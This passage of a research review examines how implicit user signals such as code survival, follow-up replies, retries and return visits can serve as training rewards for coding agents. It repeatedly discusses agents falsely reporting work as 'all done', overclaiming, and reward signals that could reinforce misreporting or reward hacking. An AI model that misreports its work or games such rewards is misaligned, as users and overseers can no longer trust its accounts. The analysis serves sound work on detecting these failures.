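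Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests for at least five months. Their *hazard ratio* is the rate at which later commits changed agent-written lines, divided by the rate for human-written lines in the same project. It was 1.01 in the first two weeks, 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 afterwards, so agent code appeared to last better than human code after the first two weeks.

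Code may remain unchanged because it works or because nobody has found its defects, so the study also examined why later commits changed the code. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agent code and 32.5% of those that changed human code. This difference is too small to suggest many hidden defects in the agent code.

Their survival result also depends on whether each line or each pull request counts equally. In their example, one pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches. The share of code that has changed is 91% if each line counts equally, but 1% if each pull request does. The advantage for agent code was statistically significant only when pull requests counted equally.

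The same team tested such choices more widely in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026). When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that later commits changed code from Devin, an agent designed to work autonomously, sooner than human code. Only 3 did when the researchers allowed for lines in the same project changing together. A company that uses code survival as a reward has to make similar choices, and they could determine which model looks better.

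Xia and Miller studied newer data from 182 projects, covering May 2025 to May 2026. Overall, later commits changed agent and human lines at similar rates, and in the raw counts a larger share of agent lines survived (75.8% against 65.6%). But agent lines received corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate than human lines (95% confidence interval 5% to 112%). By 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human ones. Most changes had other purposes, so a reward based on survival alone would not have captured this difference. The gap appeared early and then stayed roughly constant, which suggests that waiting beyond the first few weeks adds little.

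Their study also provides the most direct evidence that unread code causes trouble later. The rate of changes to agent code relative to human code was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. This is a comparison between projects, though, and the six project characteristics in the model together explained only 6% of the variation.

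Counting later fixes is more informative than counting surviving lines. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) used human annotators and a language model to check whether a later pull request repaired a fault in an earlier one. Within 30 days, 3.68% of merged agent pull requests had such a fix, compared with 2.34% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones. Half of these fixes came in the first week.

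Even so, pull requests that had received little review were not consistently more likely to need a fix. Across all projects, agent pull requests that later needed a fix had received slightly less review than the others. Within a project, however, pull requests with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of a later fix, probably because difficult changes attract more review and also contain more faults.

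A reward that counted later bug fixes would also penalise an agent for having active users. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, found that developers opened a bug fix within seven days after their AI-labelled pull requests 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often. After allowing for this general increase in activity, the study found no clear sign of extra repair work.

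A revert, which undoes an earlier change, seems a clearer sign of failure. Kraishan found that 6.1% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex had a revert within 90 days, compared with 11.5% for humans and 14.5% for Devin. But the study identified reverts from commit messages on each pull request's most-changed file, so some may have undone a different change to that file. Users also give different agents different tasks, which may explain some of the difference in revert rates.

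Some faults stay in a project for a long time. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked 464,900 issues that static analysers found in AI-written commits, and 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the code. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. Most were minor problems of style or maintainability that a team might reasonably leave alone, but in one Microsoft project, Copilot inserted a user-supplied table name directly into a database query, which could have let an attacker run their own commands. The code stayed for several weeks before a maintainer removed it, so a label based on whether code survives its first week would have counted it as a success.

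Code can also last because it is in a part of the project that rarely changes. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues predicted which files later commits would change. Predictions based on a file's size and recent history scored 0.78, compared with 0.70 for predictions based on the words in its code, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Rewarding survival would therefore tend to favour code in rarely edited files, whatever its quality.

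A longer window doesn't detect missing work either. In the payment example, a developer who discovers months later that refunds still go to the old provider will write new refund code and leave the agent's three endpoints unchanged. A record of later fixes could reveal the omission, but only if someone connects the new code to the session where the agent said "all done".

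## Reading approval and complaint in the user's next message

Unlike surviving code, the developer's next message often indicates why they left the code alone, because people who are unhappy with a result tend to explain what is wrong with it. These messages are also plentiful, so a company can gather opinions on most of an agent's responses without asking for ratings, but it first has to convert each message into a form that a training program can use.

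In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team used a language model to label more than half a million rounds of conversation between engineers and a coding assistant, then trained coding agents on the labels.

### From message to label

The labelling model, which the team calls the judge, reads one session at a time. A program first removes the agent's reasoning and reduces each tool call to a short summary, leaving mainly the user's messages and the agent's written replies. The judge works through the session in rounds, each made up of one user message and the agent's complete response. For every user message after the first, it labels the user's reaction to the agent's previous response as positive, negative or neutral. It has to cite words from the message as evidence, and it leans towards neutral when the reaction is unclear.

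| What the user writes | Label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "This time it works", then a new request | Positive | Open approval |
| A request to add a field to the data structure the agent has just proposed | Positive | The user is building on the agent's output |
| The formatting is fine but the sorting is wrong | Negative | A complaint outweighs praise in the same message |
| An error message from running the agent's code, with no comment | Negative | The agent's code failed |
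| The same command for the third time | Negative | Silent rejection: the user is still waiting for the result |
| A request for a "remember me" feature, just after the agent finished another feature | Neutral | The user may approve, but gives no sign of having looked at the result |

Silent approval is the hardest case. The Qwen team says that a user who accepts a result and adds a new requirement is implicitly approving it, but its judge gives a positive label only if the message refers to the result or uses it. If a user writes "okay" and moves on to an unrelated test, the judge gives a neutral label, whereas Heule and Katz at Cursor would count this as a success.

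The judge separately records whether the user's evaluation was fair. If a user is angry that the agent can't read a file that another program on the user's machine has locked, the label is negative and the evaluation is unfair. Approval can also be unwarranted. In one of the team's examples, a user glances at the first line of a function and writes that it looks fine, although the function would call itself forever. The label is positive, but the team's rules forbid using the response as a positive example.

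The judge rated 98.9% of evaluations fair and about 0.8% of the complaints unfair. It did not run the code and saw only summaries of the tool calls, so it could easily have missed a fault that the user had also missed.

### What the engineers wrote

The data came from senior software engineers at the company, who used the assistant for their daily work. They cover 125,528 sessions, which the paper calls trajectories, and 535,737 labelled rounds. Excluding each session's opening message, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, or roughly 82,000 complaints and 14,000 approvals. The judge's confidence was high for 81.8% of the negative labels but only 18.7% of the neutral ones.

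Most complaints concerned errors in carrying out the task (56.6%) or misunderstandings of the request (21.1%). Only 8.9% concerned missing work, so fewer than 2% of follow-ups contained such a complaint. Agents may have rarely omitted anything, or users may not have noticed the omissions before writing their next message. The judge also classified a complaint as missing work only if neither of the two larger categories applied.

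The complaint rate depends on the labelling rules as well as the agent. Baumann and colleagues found pushback in nearly half of the turns in SWE-chat, more than twice the Qwen team's rate. The two studies had different users and agents, but they also used different labelling instructions, and the Qwen team's judge tended to label messages neutral.

The last response in each session never receives a reply, and these make up 23% of all responses.

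### How well a model reads a reply

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, hand-labelled every user turn after the first in 109 chatbot conversations. When two of them sorted the same messages into positive, negative and no feedback, their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini chose the correct label 55.4% of the time. In the simpler task of detecting whether a message contained any feedback, it found only 35.9% of the messages that did. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and current judges probably do much better.

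*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) reports a higher figure, with a model's satisfaction scores for coding chats matching manual reviews in over 87% of cases. But the reviewers read the same conversations as the model, so the figure measures whether the model judges tone as other people do, not whether the user was satisfied. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* tested predictions of satisfaction against star ratings from users of a coding agent. Language models that read the whole session predicted these ratings less well than simpler statistical models, which used 15 features such as the user's sentiment and whether the agent had pushed code to the project.

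Models also flag complaints that nobody made. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent. It flagged 29,896, but on a second pass the same model rejected 46% of them because the conversation did not support them. One common mistake was to flag behaviour that GPT-5.4 classed as wrong, although the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes to be genuine.

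To avoid this mistake, the Qwen team tells the judge to ignore its own opinion of the work when it assigns a positive or negative label. As evidence that the labels are sound, the team cites the share of rounds labelled negative, which was 60.8% in the average failed session and 7.6% in the average successful one. This is weak evidence because the same judge decided which sessions had failed.

### Three ways to train on the labels

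The team compared three training methods, all of which give every token of a response the label of the user's next message. Here *y*ₜ is a token, *c*ₜ is everything before it, and π(*y*ₜ | *c*ₜ) is the probability the model gives that token.

Ordinary fine-tuning ignores the labels and trains the model to imitate every response equally. Reweighted fine-tuning weights the examples as described earlier, but token by token, with a weight *w*ₜ that depends on the token's label. It minimises

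loss = −average of *w*ₜ log π(*y*ₜ | *c*ₜ)

which is the loss for ordinary fine-tuning when every weight is 1.

The team set *w* to 1.2 for positive tokens, 1.0 for neutral ones and 0.8 for negative ones. The model therefore still imitates responses that users rejected, but a little less strongly.

Lowering the weight further made the results worse. The scores below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix real problems in software projects.

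| Weight on rejected responses | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 41.8% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0 (discarded) | 37.2% |

The team's explanation is that rejected responses still contain useful material. An agent that makes one mistake may first have found the right files, run the right commands and written mostly correct code, and discarding the response loses all of it. Discarding also probably removes many of the harder tasks, where complaints are more likely. Neither explanation accounts for the whole pattern, though. If it did, a weight of 0.5 should have done better than a weight of 0, but it did worse. Dropping every session the judge had marked as failed or abandoned brought no significant gain either.

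The third method, Span-KTO, can make a rejected response less probable. It adapts KTO, a method from 2024 that learns from single responses marked good or bad and so doesn't need two answers to the same request. It works as follows:

1. Divide the session into *spans*, each containing the agent's response to one user request, and pick out those with a positive or negative label.
2. For each of these spans, add up how much more probable its tokens are under the model in training than under a frozen copy from before training, π₀:

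   *r* = sum of [log π(*y*ₜ | *c*ₜ) − log π₀(*y*ₜ | *c*ₜ)]

3. Keep a running average *z* of this quantity, updating it after each batch with the batch's average *r̄*:

   *z* ← α*z* + (1 − α)*r̄*

4. Compute *a* = *r* − *z*, which shows whether the model has come to favour this span more than the average one. The loss is then

   −λ₊ σ(β*a*) for a positive span
   −λ₋ σ(−β*a*) for a negative span

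   where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵘ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

5. Apply the ordinary fine-tuning loss to the neutral tokens and add it to the average span loss.

The constant β sets how sharply the loss responds to *a*, and λ₊ and λ₋ set how much approvals and complaints count. The best results came with β = 0.01 and λ₋ = 1. With those values, a rejected span with *a* = 50 has a loss of −σ(−0.5), or about −0.38. If training brings *a* down to −50, the loss falls to −σ(0.5), or about −0.62, so the model learns to make that response less likely. The curve flattens at both ends, which limits how much training can lower the loss by pushing a single span further.

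This method is also sensitive to its settings. Doubling β lowered the average SWE-bench score from 47.8% to 43.8%, and halving it lowered the score to 45.5%.

### More working software

Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified it solved 59.8% of tasks, against 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning and about 55% for reweighting. On Aone-bench, an internal software engineering benchmark, it raised the score from 14.8% to 28.1%. Reweighting came close only on OctoBench, which tests whether an agent follows the instructions built into its software. There, reweighting raised the score from 62.3% to 67.0%, and Span-KTO scored 67.4%.

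SWE-bench scores depend on whether the repaired code passes tests, so a model can't raise them by pleasing a user. The agent trained on the engineers' reactions therefore wrote more working code, which is strong evidence that their follow-up messages contain useful information about quality.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the labels themselves, because Span-KTO also uses a different loss from ordinary fine-tuning. Training on shuffled labels would help separate the two. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, ran a control of this kind with customer-service agents and simulated users. Their method scores each user reaction +1 if the user confirms something or supplies information the agent asked for, −1 if the user challenges the agent, asks for clarification or has a change of mind, and 0 if the reaction is vague. It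 then compares these scores, and the verified results of the task, across several attempts at the same task:

*A* = *A*(outcome) + λ*A*(reaction), with λ no higher than 0.5

Each *A* measures how far an attempt was above or below the average. Adding the reaction term raised average success over nine sets of tasks from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter one. In a single run with the smaller model, randomising the reactions erased the gain, so the content of the reactions mattered. But these reactions were cleaner than real ones, because the simulator supplied each reaction's type directly, so no judge had to interpret a message.

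### Reports on failed tasks

The Qwen team's results include evidence against the worry that training on user reactions will teach an agent to write optimistic reports. A judge agent read SWE-bench Verified sessions from the ordinary fine-tuned model and the Span-KTO model, and scored six kinds of behaviour from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). On tasks the models failed to solve, where a false claim of success would do the most harm, Span-KTO's communication score was 26.5% higher. The team concludes that the Span-KTO agent explained problems to users more clearly. On solved tasks, the gains ranged from 0.5% to 6.8% across the six categories.

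The communication score covers much more than honesty about failure. The paper's appendix lists seven items:

- conciseness
- using the format the user asked for
- whether the user can copy and run the commands and code
- whether the agent states what is done, what is not done and what is at risk
- guidance on next steps
- remembering the user's earlier preferences
- consistency between statements and actions

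Only the fourth item directly measures whether a report is candid about unfinished work, and a misleading or missing status gets the lowest mark. The paper reports a score for the whole category, so the gain could have come mostly from shorter and tidier messages. For example, if the score is the average of the seven items and each started at 2, the whole 26.5% rise could come from the other six gaining about 0.6 points each, with no change in candour.

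The appendix puts false claims of checking in a different category, execution error. One item compares what the agent claimed to have verified with what it actually did. An agent that claims completion without checking scores 1, and one whose claim contradicts the visible evidence scores 0. Another item covers admitting limitations, such as being unable to view an image. The execution-error score rose by 13.9% on unsolved tasks. This score is closer to a measure of honesty, but it also covers how the agent handles errors and logs, and the team attributes the gain to fewer technical mistakes, such as syntax errors and incorrect commands.

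Both scores moved in the opposite direction to the one feared. This may be because users object to false reports when they catch them. One engineer in the Qwen data wrote only "Start over", and the judge recorded this as a rejection of results that the agent had claimed were complete. In the coding sessions Tang and colleagues studied, the agent had misreported the state of its work in 22.58% of the episodes where users pushed back. Span-KTO makes such responses less likely, provided the user objects in the next message.

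However, the comparison is with a model fine-tuned on the same sessions, so it doesn't show whether the Span-KTO model reports failure more honestly than the model did before any of this training. The users were also senior engineers, who were probably better than beginners at catching false reports.

### When the user believes a false report

Suppose the developer in the payment example believes the false "all done" and then asks for discount codes. Under the Qwen team's rules, that message is a new request with no evaluation, so the label is neutral. If the developer also says the payment work looks great, the label is positive.

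Neutral labels still affect training, because both reweighted fine-tuning and Span-KTO train the model to imitate neutral responses at the ordinary strength. The model therefore learns to reproduce the false "all done" along with the three good endpoints. More than three-quarters of the labels were neutral, so any false reports that users believed without comment would be in the largest part of the training data.

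The fairness label could keep a false report that the user praised out of the positive examples, because the team's rules exclude unfairly positive rounds. The judge would first have to notice from the agent's reply and summaries of its tool calls that two endpoints were missing. According to the rules, fairness has limited impact for neutral rounds.

The candid partial report gets a neutral label at best unless the developer praises it. The label is probably neutral if the developer tells the agent to continue with refunds and renewals, but it is negative if the developer asks why the agent left them out. A negative label makes Span-KTO lower the probability of the whole response, including the honest closing message and the three endpoints that work. The fairness label doesn't prevent this either, because the complaint is fair.

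A late complaint can also penalise the wrong response. If the developer discovers the refund problem after the agent has finished the discount codes, the complaint counts against the discount-code response, because the judge labels the response just before the user's message. Liu and colleagues also assign feedback to the most recent response and acknowledge that users sometimes mean an earlier one.

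Surveys of complaints have the same limitation. Tang and colleagues exclude cases in which a developer rejected the work or edited the code without comment, and they can't count failures that nobody noticed. Their 22.58% therefore covers only false reports that developers caught and objected to in the conversation.

Combining reactions with a verified outcome, as Zhao and colleagues do, reduces the problem, because a failed attempt scores below a successful one even if the user was pleased with both. But if every attempt at a task fails, the outcomes are all the same and *A*(outcome) is zero. The score then depends only on the reaction term, so a failed attempt that the user accepted scores higher than one that the user challenged. Zhao and colleagues note that their limit on λ reduces the risk of reward hacking but doesn't remove it.

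### Using the content of a reply

Reducing a message to a positive or negative label loses most of what the user wrote. "Refunds still go to the old provider" identifies the fault exactly, but once labelled, it counts the same as any other complaint. This may be one reason Liu and colleagues had mixed results when they trained two older models with KTO on such labels. For instance, one model's score on a set of difficult questions fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on conversations from a site where people compare chatbots. Some users had also praised the chatbot for answering harmful requests, so rewarding praise would have encouraged such answers.

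Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback to test whether its content helps. When the researchers had planted the fault, feedback raised the share of answers repaired from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small model and from 86.3% to 95.6% for a larger one. The gains were also large on real conversations, but those figures are less reliable because the model that checked the repairs agreed poorly with human annotators.

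A second language model then compared the two revisions directly. It preferred the larger model's feedback-based revision just 54.6% of the time in cases where only that revision had fixed a planted fault. The authors argue that earlier studies underestimated user feedback because they relied on such comparisons.

They also found that much feedback is personal. In the real conversations, a model judged that only 47.9% of the negative feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The rest reflected the user's own preferences, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. A company that trains one model for all its users has to separate such preferences from real faults.

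Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid labels altogether. Their method takes the model's response and the user's next message, *o*, and asks how probable each token of the response would have been if the model had known in advance what the user was going to write. The training signal for a token is

*A*ₜ = log π(*y*ₜ | *c*ₜ, *o*) − log π(*y*ₜ | *c*ₜ)

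If a token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05 once the model has seen the user's reply, *A*ₜ is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets "Yes, water is wet", and complains. The method penalises the extra words but not the "Yes".

Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations, selected because they contained signs of feedback, raised its score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its score on difficult maths and coding questions from 14.0% to 15.5%. Training on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead lowered the maths and coding score to 13.4%, so the quality of the replies matters for technical work. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents in use, taking both a score and directions for improvement from users' replies and the output of tools.

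In the payment example, this method could treat a candid report more fairly than Span-KTO does. If the developer replies that refunds and renewals are missing, the sentence in the report admitting this should stay probable, while a false "all done" should become less probable. The experiments used chatbots rather than coding agents, so this is a prediction.

If the developer believes the false report and changes the subject, the method would give the report little or no reinforcement, whereas the Qwen team's methods would train the model to imitate it. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that unrelated replies produce signals close to zero, and occasionally weakly positive ones. They also warn that learning from follow-ups may reward evasive or misleading answers.

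A company can also learn from what users do to the code after the model makes a suggestion. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this with the completion tool in Tencent's CodeBuddy. When the tool makes a suggestion, the system records the code on either side of the cursor, then tracks what is written between them until the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code. The code there at that point becomes the correct answer for training. Another language model cuts it down to the piece the developer needed at the time of the suggestion, and a further check removes faulty or unsafe code.

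Over five months, as the team improved this process, the acceptance rate among developers at Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The tool's share of all code rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Part of the rise in the acceptance rate may therefore have come from the tool withholding unwanted suggestions, especially since the training data included cases where the right answer was to suggest nothing.

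Echo has an advantage over code survival because its target includes code that the user adds. The authors leave applying this approach to agents to future work, but if it worked there, a developer who wrote the missing refund code would be showing the model what a complete answer looks like. A developer who believed "all done" would leave the gap, and the model would learn that three endpoints were enough. The authors recognise a related problem, that the final code may be a quick workaround instead of the best solution.

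## Session endings, retries, abandonment and return visits

A session's last response, which often contains the completion report, has no follow-up to label it. A company can still record how the session ended, whether the user asked for the same thing again, and when the user came back. These signals are available for nearly every session, but each can have opposite causes.

### What a silent ending can mean

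The developer in the payment example might close the window after the agent's last message, without replying, for any of at least six reasons.

| Why the session ended | Did the agent do the job? | Later record that could reveal the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer was satisfied | Yes | New tasks that build on the work |
| The developer gave up | No | The same request again, or no further use |
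| The developer finished the work by hand | Partly | Human edits in the same files |
| The developer moved to another tool or model | Probably not | A change of model, if it happens in the same product |
| A meeting or a phone call interrupted the developer | Unknown | The same conversation resumes |
| The developer believed a false report | No | An error message, perhaps weeks later |

A developer who is satisfied with the work and one who has been deceived by it leave the same record until the fault appears. A company that counts silence as success rewards the agent in all six cases, while one that counts it as failure penalises an agent that left the developer with nothing to add.

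Invisible failures, in which the user gives no overt sign of a problem, seem to be common. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found failures in 62,557 of them, and 79% of these were invisible. The most common pattern was the *walkaway*, in which the user leaves without getting what they came for and doesn't complain. In another common pattern, the *confidence trap*, the AI states something false with certainty and the user accepts it.

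The 79% partly reflects how many conversations in the sample were short. About 63% contained only one user message, so there was no later message in which a complaint could appear. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. However, no user saw the new answers, so the test could not show whether users would have objected to them.

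Language models also have trouble recognising a walkaway. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read only the transcripts, their agreement on which conversations were walkaways was 0.16 after allowing for chance. It rose to 0.81 when both worked from the same short report of signals that models had extracted from each conversation. Annotators who read the same summary tend to agree more, though, whether or not they are right.

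The results are more encouraging for software development, which had the strongest association with visible failures among the ten most common subjects. Potts and Sudhof attribute this to expert users who can check the output and tend to object when it is wrong.

### Where one session stops and the next begins

A log may not contain a clear end to a session, so the company has to define one. It might end the session when the user opens a new conversation, closes the editor, or does nothing for a set time. Commits don't reliably mark the end of a session, because one session can span several commits and several sessions can contribute to one commit, as Baumann and colleagues note.

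The definition of a session can change the reward label. Suppose the developer reads "all done", goes to lunch, and returns 45 minutes later to write in the same conversation that refunds are failing. If sessions end after 30 minutes of inactivity, the log records a session that ended without a complaint and a return visit within the hour. If a session lasts as long as the conversation, the log records one session with a complaint about the completion report. The same user behaviour could therefore earn the false report a reward under the first definition, but it earns a penalty under the second.

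Time limits also affect measures of effort. When Baumann and colleagues calculate session length, they leave out any period of more than two minutes in which neither the user nor the agent acts. This removes coffee breaks, but also time the developer spends reading the agent's code.

### Lessons from search engines and voice assistants

Search companies were the first to deal with sessions that end without feedback from the user. They generally treated a search without a click as a failure until *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) introduced the idea of *good abandonment*, where the results page itself answers the question. For example, someone who searches for an exchange rate can read it there and leave.

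The three Google researchers sampled 3,600 abandoned searches from the United States, Japan and China. They defined a search as abandoned if the user neither clicked a result nor searched again within 24 hours. They judged from the wording of each search whether an ideal results page could have satisfied the user. The share that could have been satisfied ranged from 19% for searches on computers in Japan to 55% for searches on phones in the United States. These are upper bounds, since nobody asked the users. The researchers also looked at Google's actual results for these searches and judged that the page clearly or possibly met the need for 56% of those on computers and 70% of those on phones.

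*Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016) describes how search engines complicated the older view of abandonment as dissatisfaction when they began to answer more questions directly. Abandonment is also hard to interpret for a coding agent, because the agent tries to leave the user with nothing more to do.

Greater use can also signal worse service. Kohavi (2012) describes an experiment in which a bug made Microsoft's search engine, Bing, show very poor results. The number of distinct searches per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue improved too. A company that chose the version with the most searches would have released the bug, even though users were presumably searching again because their first attempt had failed.

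People often rephrase a request when Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, gets it wrong. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2019) describes a system Amazon used to learn from these attempts. The system pools them across users in a Markov chain, a model in which each phrasing leads to the next with some probability until the attempts end. If many people who fail with one phrasing then succeed with another, Alexa can substitute the second phrasing automatically. The system reduced what Amazon calls customer friction by more than 30%, and it improved 11.8 cases for every one it made worse.

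According to *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), users' later feedback depends on how the system rewrote their requests, and a system that ignores this makes more errors over time. A company that trains a coding agent on retries could have a similar problem, because each new version of the agent changes what users see and therefore what they ask for again.

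### What users did after an agent failed

Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, studied retries and return visits in SharpInsight, an agent their team operates. It answers business questions and writes reports in Chinese. It is not a coding agent, and its users can't run tests on its reports. After removing an internal test account and clicks on suggested prompts, the researchers had 8,537 turns in 4,393 sessions from 1,136 users, counting each conversation as a session.

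A program marked a turn as failed if the agent did not deliver a proper answer, for example because the answer was empty. Failures occurred in 3.6% of turns and 5.6% of sessions, and affected 10.3% of users.

| What users did | After a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the request in the next message | 51.5% | 12.6% |
| Repeated the request in the next session, if there was one | 38.6% | 6.4% |
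| Median time before the next session | 9 minutes | 18.2 hours |
| Returned within seven days | 79.1% | 60.4% |
| Returned within seven days, not counting repeats | 47.5% | 55.7% |

A retry was about four times as likely after a failed turn as after a successful one, but there were far more successful turns. If these rates applied to every turn, 1,000 turns would include 36 failures, about 19 of them retried, and 964 successes, about 121 of them retried. Only about 13% of retries would follow a recorded failure.

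Some of the 121 probably followed failures that the program missed, since it found only a third of the failures that a language model identified in a sample. Other users may have wanted a second version or the same analysis with new data. Developers also repeat requests routinely, such as asking an agent to run the tests after each change. A reward that penalised every retry would therefore penalise many good responses.

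Long sessions look like a warning sign in these data. Only 3.4% of sessions with one turn contained a failure, compared with 16.7% of those with five or more. But if each turn has an independent 3.6% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in five turns is

1 − (1 − 0.036)⁵ ≈ 0.167

which is also 16.7%. Longer sessions could therefore have more failures simply because they have more turns. Penalising length would be a particular problem for the candid partial report, since a developer who learns that refunds and renewals are missing has a reason to continue the session.

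### Why failures brought users back

The return figures are the most surprising, because a company that rewarded its agent whenever a user came back within a week would have rewarded more failures than successes. Many users whose sessions failed came back because they still needed the answer.

Ren and Ahn responded by no longer counting a return if the user repeated the earlier request. Their program splits each request into pairs of adjacent characters and calculates

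overlap = pairs found in both requests / pairs found in either request

It treats two requests as the same if their overlap is at least 0.6. With these repeats removed, the return rate was lower after failure, as one would hope, but the margins of error for the two rates overlap.

The researchers also acknowledge that the new measure removes exactly the kind of visit that failures produce. Subtracting these repeat visits accounts for nearly all of the change. Multiplying each original return rate by the share of next sessions that were not repeats gives 79.1% × (1 − 0.386) = 48.6% after failure and 60.4% × (1 − 0.064) = 56.5% after success, close to the reported 47.5% and 55.7%. The study gives good evidence against using raw return as a reward, but much weaker evidence that the corrected version measures satisfaction.

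The correction could even favour a false completion report. Suppose a developer asks an assistant to "move all five payment endpoints to the new provider". If the assistant honestly reports that two remain, the developer might return the next day and write "move the last two payment endpoints to the new provider". The two requests share 35 of 48 pairs, an overlap of 0.73, so the visit counts as a repeat and earns no credit. If the assistant falsely reports "all done", the developer might return with "add discount codes to the checkout page". This request has an overlap of 0.19 with the original, so the visit counts as a real return.

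Ren and Ahn set their threshold for Chinese. A company would probably choose a different one for English, where a pair of characters carries less meaning. A method that compared meanings instead of characters would still have to distinguish finishing a job from repeating it.

### Checking a measure against known failures

Ren and Ahn call the check that exposed the problem a *Goodhart test*, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A measure fails the test if it improves when an earlier stage of the work gets worse. Raw return failed because it was higher when the agent had not delivered an answer. Searches per user would also have failed in the Bing experiment.

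Response time, which product teams often monitor, would probably be a poor measure too. In SharpInsight's normal mode, 38.7% of answers that arrived within five seconds were failures, compared with at most 0.2% of those that took between 10 and 120 seconds. More empty answers would therefore make the agent look faster.

To apply the test, a company needs another way to find out when the work got worse. SharpInsight's logs record whether an answer arrived, but not whether it was right or whether the agent described it honestly. Ren and Ahn had two language models look for overclaiming in a sample of 107 sessions. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 53 cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 15, and their agreement was only 0.21 after correcting for chance. The researchers dropped this item from their analysis, so they could not test whether users return more or less often after an agent overclaims.

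They also found contradictions that users could easily have missed. To save money, they first gave the judging models only the beginning and end of long reports, about 6% of the text, and the models found no contradictions in roughly 90% of the reports. When the models read 20 reports in full, they found contradictions in 19. A user who skims the opening and conclusion might be satisfied with those 19 and come back, and the return visit would count in the agent's favour.

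Another weakness of retries is that their rate varies a great deal between users. Ren and Ahn randomly split their users into two halves 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven measures, including retries. A test that treated every turn as independent found at least one false difference in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users could shift a rate. Their replacement test allows for this but is not very sensitive to changes in retries. Users repeated a request after 13.6% of turns overall, and this figure would have to rise by 18.1 percentage points for the test to detect the change 80% of the time. A large coding company has far more users, but it would still have to account for the fact that turns from the same developer are not independent.

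### Outcomes missing from the records

Ren and Ahn do not count a silent ending as a success. For the 107 sessions that the models examined, they used four labels:

- *blocked*, if the user abandoned the task or expressed frustration
- *struggled*, if the user had to repeat a request or restore lost context
- *censored*, if the session had only one turn and showed none of these signs
- *smooth*, for the remaining sessions

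Of the 107 sessions, 14 were smooth, 34 struggled, 13 blocked and 46 censored. Counting the censored sessions as successes instead of excluding them would more than double the apparent success rate, from 23% (14 of 61) to 56% (60 of 107). Neither figure describes SharpInsight's users as a whole, because the sample deliberately included more difficult sessions.

They argue for a separate label because users who fail silently tend to leave first, so the outcome itself affects whether it is observed. Later visits can provide some of the missing information. Single-turn sessions made up 63.4% of the total, and users returned after 71.5% of them, so the researchers could check whether they repeated the request. The other 28.5% of single-turn sessions, about 18% of all sessions, remained censored.

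Leaving out censored sessions can also bias the result. A language model rated how well each SWE-chat session met the user's requests, and the average was 73.2 out of 100, but the dataset lacks sessions in which the user threw everything away. Baumann and colleagues calculate what would happen if these missing sessions made up a share *a* of all sessions and each scored zero:

average = (1 − *a*) × 73.2

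| Share of all sessions abandoned and missing | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2 |
| 10% | 65.9 |
| 20% | 58.6 |
| 30% | 51.2 |

The true share of missing sessions is unknown, and a score of zero may be too low for them, because a developer can learn something from code they throw away. If the missing sessions made up 20% of the total and scored 50 on average, the overall average would be 68.6.

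Leaving out abandoned sessions can change which of two agents scores higher if users abandon one more often. Suppose Agent A averages 75 on recorded sessions but users abandon 30% of its sessions, while Agent B averages 70 and users abandon 10%. A company that saw only the recorded sessions would choose A, but scoring abandoned sessions at zero lowers A's average to 52.5 and B's to 63.

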